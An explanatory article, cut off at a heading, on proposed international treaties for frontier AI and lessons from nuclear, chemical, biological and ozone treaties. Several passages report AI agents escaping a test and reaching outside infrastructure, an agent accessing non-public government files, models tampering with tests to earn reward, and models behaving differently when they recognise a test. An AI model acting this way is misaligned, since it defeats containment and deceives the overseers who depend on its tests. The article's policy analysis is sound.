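# International treaties on advanced AI development, and how research findings become policy text

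## Treaties, frontier AI and alignment: the basic terms

An international treaty on advanced AI would be a written agreement in which states accept legal duties about how governments and companies build, test or use frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems can write software, summarise research and carry out long tasks on a computer. Proposals range from a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, to a channel through which two governments could warn each other of accidents. No treaty limiting the development of frontier AI was in force in early December 2026. Any such treaty would depend heavily on research, because its duties would concern things that only researchers can measure. It would also depend on whether officials kept the stated limits of that research when they turned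 it into legal language.

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 national statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That same week, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

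### Why states might want a treaty

The usual argument starts from a coordination problem, in which each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, describes the problem in its *Summary* of a draft agreement from November 2025. It says that nobody gains from building superhuman machines that then go rogue, but that AI brings real benefits and no state wants to fall behind its rivals.

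If two states would each most like to see both hold back, and would race only for fear that the other will, reliable information may be enough to prevent a race. Once each can see that the other has held back, neither has a reason to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to race while the other holds back. Information alone is not enough in that case, because each state gains by cheating a partner that complies, so an agreement also needs penalties, or benefits that only members receive. It is hard to tell from public statements which game the United States and China are playing, since a government that hopes to race alone has good reason to praise caution.

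Developers face a commercial version of the same problem. National law can settle it between two companies in one country, but it does much less about harm from abroad. In July 2026, AI agents (models that run with software tools and act without step-by-step instructions) escaped from a test conducted by the US developer OpenAI and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics portal. *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, published by Biometric Update, reports that a government review found no access to sensitive personal data, so the harm in the Australian case seems to have been slight. Both incidents happened during testing, before the systems reached customers, so Australia could not have prevented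 the incident there by regulating products on the Australian market.

### How states make and change a treaty

Most of the rules for treaty-making are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codified customs that states already followed. Delegations negotiate a text and then adopt it, which fixes its form and content. A conference convened to adopt a treaty does so by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*.

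Some forums work by consensus instead, so any one member country can block a decision. UN discussion of autonomous weapons, which goes back to 2013 according to Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, now takes place in such a forum, under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. In November 2026 seven countries proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the week ended with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, although campaigners noted that most countries supported work toward a treaty.

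After adoption a text goes through several further steps:

- **Signature.** Where a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not yet commit a state to its duties. A signatory may go on to ratify, and in the meantime must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as the International Atomic Energy Agency explains in the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*.
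- **Ratification.** This is the formal act by which a state consents to the duties, often after a vote in its parliament. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect.
- **Entry into force.** The treaty becomes binding when it meets a condition in its own text, usually a number or list of ratifications. The Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, for instance, requires five, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. A state that has consented to a treaty in force is a party to it.

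The wait can be long. The Vienna Convention itself, adopted in May 1969, entered into force in January 1980.

A state may also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes some duty for that state alone. A reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and the treaty may prohibit reservations altogether, according to a UN glossary that WUNRN reposted in *Terms for UN Member State Treaty Actions, as RESERVATIONS* (2013). Drafters of an AI treaty would have to think about reservations early, because one that exempted military systems, for example, could exclude the projects that most worried the other parties.

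Treaties on technical subjects need ways to change. Drafters often put lists, quantities and test methods in an annex, an attachment that parties can revise by a lighter procedure than the main text. They can also begin with a framework convention, which sets general duties and institutions and leaves specific limits to later agreements known as protocols. States did this to protect the ozone layer, adopting a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. An optional protocol lets willing states go further than the rest, but it creates two tiers of obligation.

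An amendment changes the treaty for all its parties and, unless the text provides otherwise, needs the consent of all of them. That requirement is hard to meet when the technology changes within months. Under MIRI's draft, a technical body could update most definitions and numerical limits, subject to a veto by an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China. Fundamental changes would need the Council's consensus. The draft would let a state withdraw after twelve months' notice, during which the other members could act to ensure that it did not keep the means to pursue superintelligence.

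### Binding and non-binding instruments

Under the test in the *Treaty Reference Guide*, an instrument is a treaty if states or international organisations concluded it in writing, under international law, and meant it to create legal rights and duties. Its title matters very little. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong meets the test, but the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment does not, because its signatories wanted only to state aspirations.

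Agreements on AI already take several legal forms. The Council of Europe convention is a treaty. A political declaration states shared policy without creating legal duties. In the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, for example, the United States and nine partners promised to protect AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", which is American officials' new term for what others call AI. In a voluntary accord, the participants, who may be companies, make promises that no court will enforce. US technology firms made such a promise at the White House in September 2026 when they accepted outside auditors, a pledge that President Trump called "morally binding".

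A technical standard specifies how to do something, such as run a test or label a system, and is voluntary until a law, contract or treaty makes it compulsory. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, plans to publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Non-binding texts can still influence conduct. An opinion article in the Indian Express, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, cites eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, which a UN expert group produced in 2015 and the General Assembly endorsed. The writer credits them with building habits of consultation and a common language, but concedes that the process took about a decade and that the UN body now responsible for the subject is still non-binding.

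### How developers build a frontier model, and where a rule could apply

A frontier model is a neural network, an enormous set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network vast amounts of text and other data and has it predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This continues for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

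Pre-training is a natural stage to regulate because it needs large, expensive facilities and because inspectors could in principle estimate how much compute it uses. A treaty could set a threshold, a level of compute above which some duty begins. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of training above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and prohibit it above 10<sup>24</sup>. That ceiling is very low by current standards. MIRI cites an estimate that, as of 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Rules could also start earlier, with the chips, since a handful of companies design and manufacture most of them.

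After pre-training, a network can continue text well but is poor at following instructions, so developers give it further training, called post-training. People write example answers, or compare two answers and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. In reinforcement learning more generally, the model attempts a task such as a programming problem, the attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training has often added a great deal of ability with much less compute than pre-training, so a threshold that counted only pre-training could miss important gains. MIRI's draft sets a separate, lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for post-training.

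The developer may then deploy the model as a chatbot or as an agent. Software around an agent carries out each action the model selects, returns the result and prompts the model for the next one, sometimes for hours. Rules at this stage could require tests before release, restrict who gets access or oblige developers to report incidents. They would come too late for some purposes. Nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them. Developers also use models internally, including to help build the next ones. The AI Security Institute told the British government in November 2026 that this trend had brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times article *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A rule that applied only to public release would not cover this internal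 use, or the tests that went wrong in July.

### Alignment, evaluation, safety cases and loss of control

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals and respects the limits its developers intend. It is separate from capability, which is what the system can do. Alignment is difficult because of how AI systems are trained. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour that scores well, and the score is only a stand-in for what the developer wanted. An agent rewarded when its code passes a set of tests may learn to write good code or to tamper with the tests, and the developer cannot tell which from the score alone.

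An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Success shows that the system has an ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, since better instructions or tools might have produced a success. Tests of behaviour can also mislead because a model may be able to recognise a test, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

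Developers can combine such results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For example, to support the claim that an agent will do no serious damage outside its test environment, a developer might argue that the agent lacks the skill to get out, and offer evaluations as evidence. Or it might accept that the agent has the skill and argue that isolation and monitoring would stop it. The July incident is relevant to this second argument because the isolation failed. A safety case sets out the steps of the argument so that a reviewer can find the weak one, which a general assurance of safety does not allow.

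Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The UN's scientific panel on AI called the Hugging Face incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to loss of control, which is a weaker claim than saying that humans had fully lost control. In a letter to the British government, the AI Security Institute said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". It also believed that, on the present course, AI capabilities "could" advance faster than the ability to oversee them, but it remained "highly uncertain" about this. Prime Minister Andy Burnham read that qualification aloud to a parliamentary committee. His office's press release quotes him as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", in a sentence without such a qualification.

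### Stopping development, making it safer, and avoiding misunderstandings

People who call for "an AI treaty" may want different things. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would bar the parties from building superintelligence, limit training and restrict some research, while allowing narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. To verify compliance with such a ban, inspectors would need to show that no banned work is happening anywhere in a party's territory.

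Burnham wants AI development to continue more safely. He hopes the G20 will agree a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's presidency in 2027, built on four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage the risks; and the technology serves the public and is kept from bad actors. None of the four limits how capable a system may become. Compliance would depend on the quality of the evidence about each system, and so on how far alignment research had progressed. The compact's legal form was still undecided in early December 2026. Few people knew what shape it would take, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico.

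Preventing misunderstandings between states is a more modest aim. The United States and China have discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, so that neither mistakes an accident for an attack, but VOA reported in mid-November that it was not yet operational. Such a channel would not require inspections of data centres, but officials would have to answer and believe one another. It could work perfectly while both countries built systems that neither could control. A ban on large training runs could also hold for years without anyone learning how to make a larger model safe.

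The aims can support one another. MIRI's suggested route to its ban begins with a joint commitment by the United States and China not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. Secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs come next, followed by verifiable limits on training. But agreement on one aim is poor evidence of agreement on another. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in major military actions that use AI. That understanding concerns the use of AI in war and does not limit its development. In the same remarks, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argued that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead.

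## What nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties achieved

Governments that distrusted one another have agreed to limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, with very different results. Much of the difference came from whether inspectors had something physical to count and whether they could visit sites that a government had not declared.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

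The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five parties that qualify are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help other states to make them. The other parties, more than 180, promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

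The non-nuclear states received two promises in exchange, both set out in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office). Article IV recognises every party's right to civil nuclear energy and obliges the parties to share equipment, materials and know-how as fully as possible. Article VI obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and on ending the arms race "at an early date".

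The non-nuclear states' side of this bargain is easier to check than the nuclear-weapon states' side. A non-nuclear state must accept inspection of all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Article VI sets no numerical target or deadline and provides for no inspections, so nobody can say exactly when a nuclear-weapon state broke it. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control, writes in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the major nuclear powers have failed to make progress on disarmament for more than 15 years. That seems too harsh on the period up to 2018, when the United States and Russia both reduced their deployed forces to agreed limits, but it is a fair description of the period since.

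The record on the spread of weapons is better. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. The difference does not measure the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Kennedy's warning is a poor baseline and alliances and cost also held governments back. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it.

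The text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is very hard to change. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article V still promises non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, although governments long ago dropped the 1960s idea of using them to dig canals and harbours.

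### How the IAEA counts nuclear material

The IAEA uses reports and inspections, known as safeguards, to check whether non-nuclear states are keeping their treaty commitments. Its basic method is accountancy. A plant's operator records how much uranium or plutonium came in, how much went out and how much should be left, and inspectors measure what is there. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits.

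Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", which its 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure allows for losses in manufacturing.

How soon inspectors must notice a diversion of nuclear material depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. The estimate assumes the state has already built its conversion plant, tested the process and assembled all the non-nuclear parts. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary adds detection goals, which set how often inspectors visit.

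| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, such as oxides | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

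In the first row, a state could have bomb components ready in ten days, while the IAEA could take a month to notice and still meet its goal. Conversion time excludes transport and final assembly, and the time those steps take narrows the gap but may not close it. So for metal, safeguards work mainly by deterring states with the risk of exposure. The IAEA calls the strength of that deterrent "essentially non-quantifiable".

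Inspectors rarely measure everything, and the 2001 glossary gives 90% as a "high" probability of detection and 20% as "low". Suppose a store holds 100 sealed cans, each with one kilogram of plutonium. A thief has to empty eight to get a significant quantity. An inspector who opens cans at random, and always recognises an empty one, must open 25 for a 91% chance of finding at least one of the eight. Opening three gives a 22% chance. The inspector can open so few cans because a bomb needs a known minimum amount of plutonium. If one can were enough for a bomb, the inspector would have to open 90 for a 90% chance of finding the empty one.

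### What inspectors missed in Iraq and found in North Korea

Iraq was an NPT party under full IAEA safeguards throughout the 1980s. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors mandated by the UN Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a weapon. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research complex that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. Their routine inspections had raised no alarm because they covered only the material that Iraq had declared.

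In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. It could take some of the new measures under its existing powers, such as collecting environmental samples at places its inspectors could already visit. Other measures needed new consent from states, and the agency put these into the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts an additional protocol reports on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and gives inspectors access to more places.

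The agency can then assess the country as a whole. If it finds no indication of diversion or undeclared work, it may draw its "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. Finding no indications does not prove that there are no undiscovered sites, but it is hard to see what stronger evidence anyone could offer.

The agency can conclude much less about some countries. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's findings for 2024 covered only specific items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states, which accept inspections voluntarily. Even a state without nuclear weapons may remove material from safeguards while using it for a permitted military purpose, such as submarine propulsion.

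In North Korea, unlike in Iraq, the inspectors caught the discrepancy. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the IAEA's samples indicated several. The government announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect, and finally withdrew in January 2003. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Article X of the treaty permits withdrawal on three months' notice if a state decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The article does not require the state to hand back or dismantle what it built as a member.

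### Counting warheads under New START

Beginning in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons but not to give them up. A warhead is small enough to hide in a shed, so their treaties mainly limited the missiles, silos, submarines and bombers used to deliver warheads, because satellites can see them. The START I treaty of 1991 assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and multiplied it by the number of missiles of that type. The result was an upper limit that could exceed the true total.

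New START, which took effect in February 2011, counted more directly. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, it allowed each side:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers;
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers;
- 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, so that neither side could keep a large reserve of empty launchers ready to fill.

For missiles, the count was the actual number of re-entry vehicles, the protective shells that each carry one warhead back through the atmosphere. A bomber counted as one warhead even though it could carry 16 to 20. The negotiators settled on this arbitrary number because both sides normally kept bomber weapons in storage, so inspectors would have found none on board.

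The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains how warhead inspections worked. Twice a year, each side declared its totals, with a figure for every missile and submarine base. When inspectors arrived at a base at short notice, their hosts also had to declare the number of re-entry vehicles on each missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, which the hosts could cover to hide their design as long as the number remained visible. Because the hosts did not know which missile the inspectors would choose, any false declaration risked detection.

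Each side could make ten such inspections a year, plus eight at sites that held only non-deployed systems. Both sides used all 18 in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, an American account from 2012. By then the two governments had also exchanged more than 2,300 notifications about their forces.

Inspections stopped with the covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia announced it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending data, and the United States withheld its own in response. For 2024 the U.S. State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but thought it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of the year. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this assessment came from satellites and other national intelligence. So intelligence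 alone could rule out a big breach but not a small one. The State Department added that inspections and data would have reduced the uncertainty but not removed it.

New START allowed one five-year extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits informally for a year. Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). American officials objected that the treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons or limit China's growing arsenal. China says that the two larger powers must cut their arsenals first. A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

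New START did not limit warheads in storage, which makes a rapid build-up possible. FAS estimates that the United States could put up to 800 weapons on its bombers, hundreds of them within days or weeks. It could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. If the United States and Russia both loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double, though FAS considers that highly unlikely.

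On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

### Chemical weapons: a ban defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapon for all its parties, with no exemption like the one the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives five nuclear-weapon states. Its drafters had to account for chemicals that also have civilian uses. Water companies disinfect with chlorine, and ink makers use thiodiglycol, which can also be used to make mustard gas.

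The convention therefore defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and amount fit that purpose. This rule, called the general-purpose criterion, covers even substances that nobody has invented yet. When an attacker poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 with a Novichok nerve agent, the convention's lists did not include the Novichok family. The criterion already covered these chemicals, and the parties added them to the lists the following year.

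Inspectors cannot directly observe what a chemical is intended for, so the convention also sorts chemicals into three schedules for routine checks. Schedule 1 contains chemicals such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use, and a state may hold at most one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use, including thiodiglycol, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk. A state must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, and plant sites that make more than 200 tonnes are open to inspection. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

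Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that party's territory, declared or not. The accused government cannot refuse, although it may shield unrelated secrets. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. On paper this is stronger than anything in the NPT, but no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. If inspectors find nothing, the government that demanded the inspection looks foolish and may face a demand in return.

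The Chemical Weapons Convention's greatest success is the destruction of declared stockpiles. The states that had declared them destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents while OPCW inspectors monitored the work. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 11 years after the extended deadline.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other states helped to remove and destroy. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018. The general-purpose criterion made that use of chlorine illegal, but ordinary inspections could hardly have prevented it, because Syria could legally own chlorine.

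### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, uses a similar test of purpose. Parties may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The convention has no schedules, mandatory declarations or inspectorate. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

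The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official documents. After signing, it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, largely under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the extent of the programme from scientists who began defecting in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

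In 1995 negotiators began work on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would not detect cheating and would expose commercial secrets and defensive research. The first objection had some force, because a laboratory can start a culture from a single vial and destroy it before a visit, and the fermenter it uses can also make vaccines. Supporters answered that visits would at least have made a large programme harder to hide. This also had some force, because the Soviet programme had employed tens of thousands of people.

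| Treaty | What it controls | How parties check | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Nuclear weapons outside five states; civil nuclear material | IAEA accountancy and inspections; wider access where a state accepts an additional protocol | Nine nuclear-armed states; Iraq cheated in secret; North Korea withdrew |
| New START (2011–2026) | US and Russian long-range missiles, bombers and deployed warheads | Data exchange, satellites, up to 18 inspections a year for each side | Both sides met the limits in 2018; inspections stopped in 2020; expired without a successor |
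| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | All toxic chemicals held for weapons purposes | Declarations, routine inspections, challenge inspections | Declared stockpiles gone by 2023; Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Germs and toxins without a peaceful justification | Voluntary information; complaints to the Security Council | A vast Soviet programme went on for years after signing |

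### Where the comparison with AI helps

The closest equivalents in AI to fissile material and reactors are specialised chips and data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out MIRI's draft treaty, argues that tracking these chips would be a practical way to verify limits on training. Under its plan, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how owners use them.

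Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, so they set a low ceiling on compute. The IAEA also chose cautious numbers under uncertainty when it defined the significant quantity, and inspectors have been able to work with them for decades.

The older treaties also answer some common objections. New START's inspectors counted warheads under covers, and chemical firms have accepted OPCW visits since 1997, so there is precedent for inspections that protect the secrets companies will worry about. The chemical convention combines a broad ban based on purpose with a narrower list for routine checks, which answers officials who will say that no list of dangerous systems can keep up with the technology. Chips may even be easier to control than plutonium in one way. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while a chip becomes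 outdated within a few years, so a state that loses access to new chips soon falls behind.

### Where the comparison misleads

Nuclear inspectors can detect theft by checking whether material is missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find no shortfall. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Once trained, a model is more like a germ culture, which can also be multiplied from a tiny sample, and the Biological Weapons Convention has the worst record of the four treaties.

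The dangerous amount of training compute also changes, because better algorithms and data let developers get more capable models from the same compute each year. Scher and colleagues accept this, which is why their draft would also restrict research into algorithms, and they warn that new methods of development could weaken the whole agreement. By contrast, the IAEA glossary of 2022 lists the same significant quantities of nuclear material as the 2001 edition, because the physics of a bomb had not changed. Modern centrifuges are easier to hide than the huge enrichment plants of the 1940s, which made it easier to obtain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, but they did not reduce the amount that a bomb needs.

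Chips also differ from plutonium in that a small number can do the work of a large number by running for longer. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, managed about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in large training runs. At that rate, reaching MIRI's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, which is a month on 1,000 chips or nearly ten months on 100. The IAEA calls the nuclear equivalent "protracted diversion", in which a state removes a little material at a time. Inspectors can hope to catch that in the yearly accounts. A hundred chips in an ordinary office building would be much harder to find than a frontier data centre, so a low ceiling is far harder to verify than a high one.

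The most serious difference may be the kind of danger. Safeguards are designed to detect a government secretly moving material from a permitted use to a forbidden one, whereas the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 came out of a test by a well-known company. An inspector could have confirmed that every chip was at its declared address and doing its declared work, and still missed the problem. Inspectors can confirm by counting chips that nobody is training above a limit, but not that a system below the limit is under control.

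The nuclear comparison seems sound before a model exists, when a project still needs a large stock of traceable hardware, but poor afterwards. A treaty based on it would have to apply before a model is built and set a ceiling on computing power that its parties could lower as algorithms improved. An amendment rule like the NPT's would make lowering the ceiling nearly impossible.

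## The Montreal Protocol and treaties that change with the science

Governments can tighten the limits in the Montreal Protocol without ratifying anything new. They did so at six meetings between 1990 and 2007. The treaty began with a modest cut in eight chemicals and now requires a near-complete phase-out of about a hundred.

### What scientists knew in 1985 and 1987

Ozone in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In the early 1970s the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would carry ozone-destroying chlorine into the stratosphere. Nobody knew how bad the damage would be. *The Antarctic ozone hole* (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014) recounts that an American scientific review in 1982 put the expected ozone loss at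 5–9% over a century if CFC use kept growing at its 1977 rate.

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, when they had little more than such forecasts. It set no limits on any substance, but the parties promised to do research, share data and control activities "should it be found" that these damage the ozone layer (Centre for International Law, *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*). They also agreed on how to adopt protocols, which saved time when the evidence changed.

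In May 1985 British scientists reported that October ozone levels over Antarctica had dropped by about 30%. No study had predicted a loss of that size or in that place. Researchers still disagreed about the cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which set the first limits, in September 1987. An expedition was then in Antarctica testing the explanations, and its findings in October pointed to chlorine, according to a timeline in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. By the following May the evidence was "irrefutable", according to Zurer's *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctic*.

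### From a freeze to a phase-out

The 1987 protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. The original text, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required developed countries to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. The cut to 50% would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, together accounting for two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise.

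Each limit applies to a total weighted by ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a kilogram of a substance does compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. A country that consumes 100 tonnes of CFC-11 (potential 1.0) and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 (potential 0.8) has a calculated level of 100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140 tonnes. It can meet its target by cutting whichever chemical is cheaper to replace. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so countries don't have to measure leaks from millions of refrigerators.

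Scientists soon calculated that halving CFC use would not stop chlorine from building up. The parties then moved quickly.

| Year | Decision | Evidence at the time | Limit on the main CFCs in developed countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Forecasts of slow loss | None |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Antarctic hole observed, cause in dispute | 50% of the 1986 level from 1998 |
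| 1990 | London meeting | Chlorine confirmed as the cause in Antarctica; smaller losses over the Northern Hemisphere | Zero from 2000 |
| 1992 | Copenhagen meeting | Losses at middle latitudes in summer as well as winter | Zero from 1996 |

### Adjustments and amendments

The parties set the new deadlines in 1990 and 1992 through adjustment, a procedure in Article 2 of the protocol (the current text is in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*). The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting. The parties try to agree by consensus. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Six months after formal notice, the new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it.

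The protocol allows no reservations, so a government that cannot accept an adjustment has to give a year's notice and leave the treaty. In practice, the parties have always reached consensus. The possibility of losing a vote presumably makes a lone objector more willing to compromise.

Some adjustments change only a few words. One, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula that caps HCFCs, a less damaging substitute for CFCs.

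An adjustment can only change the rules for substances the protocol already covers. The parties have used amendments, which bind only the states that ratify them, to add new groups of substances. The London meeting produced both. Its adjustments, agreed on 29 June 1990, took effect eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added carbon tetrachloride and other chemicals, took 25 months to enter into force, in August 1992. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits the HFCs that replaced CFCs and HCFCs, took more than two years to enter into force, and about 175 of the protocol's 198 parties have accepted it.

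### The assessment panels

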